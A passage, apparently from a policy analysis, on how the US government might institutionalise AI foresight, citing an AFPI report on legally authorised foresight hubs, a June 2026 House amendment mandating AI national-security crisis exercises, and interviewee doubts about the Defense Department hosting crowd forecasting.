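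An office that depends on one director's support can disappear when that director leaves, so others want Congress to act. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for "hubs of strategic AI foresight" with legal authority, and names CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. CAISI would bring test results that ODNI lacks, but it has less influence over intelligence analysts. An amendment submitted in June to the House Rules Committee (2026) would require classified and unclassified exercises on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis. Exercises let officials practise responding to a warning, but they don't show how likely the crisis is. The amendment appears to give the job to the Defense Department, which three of the interviewees said would be a poor place for crowd forecasting.
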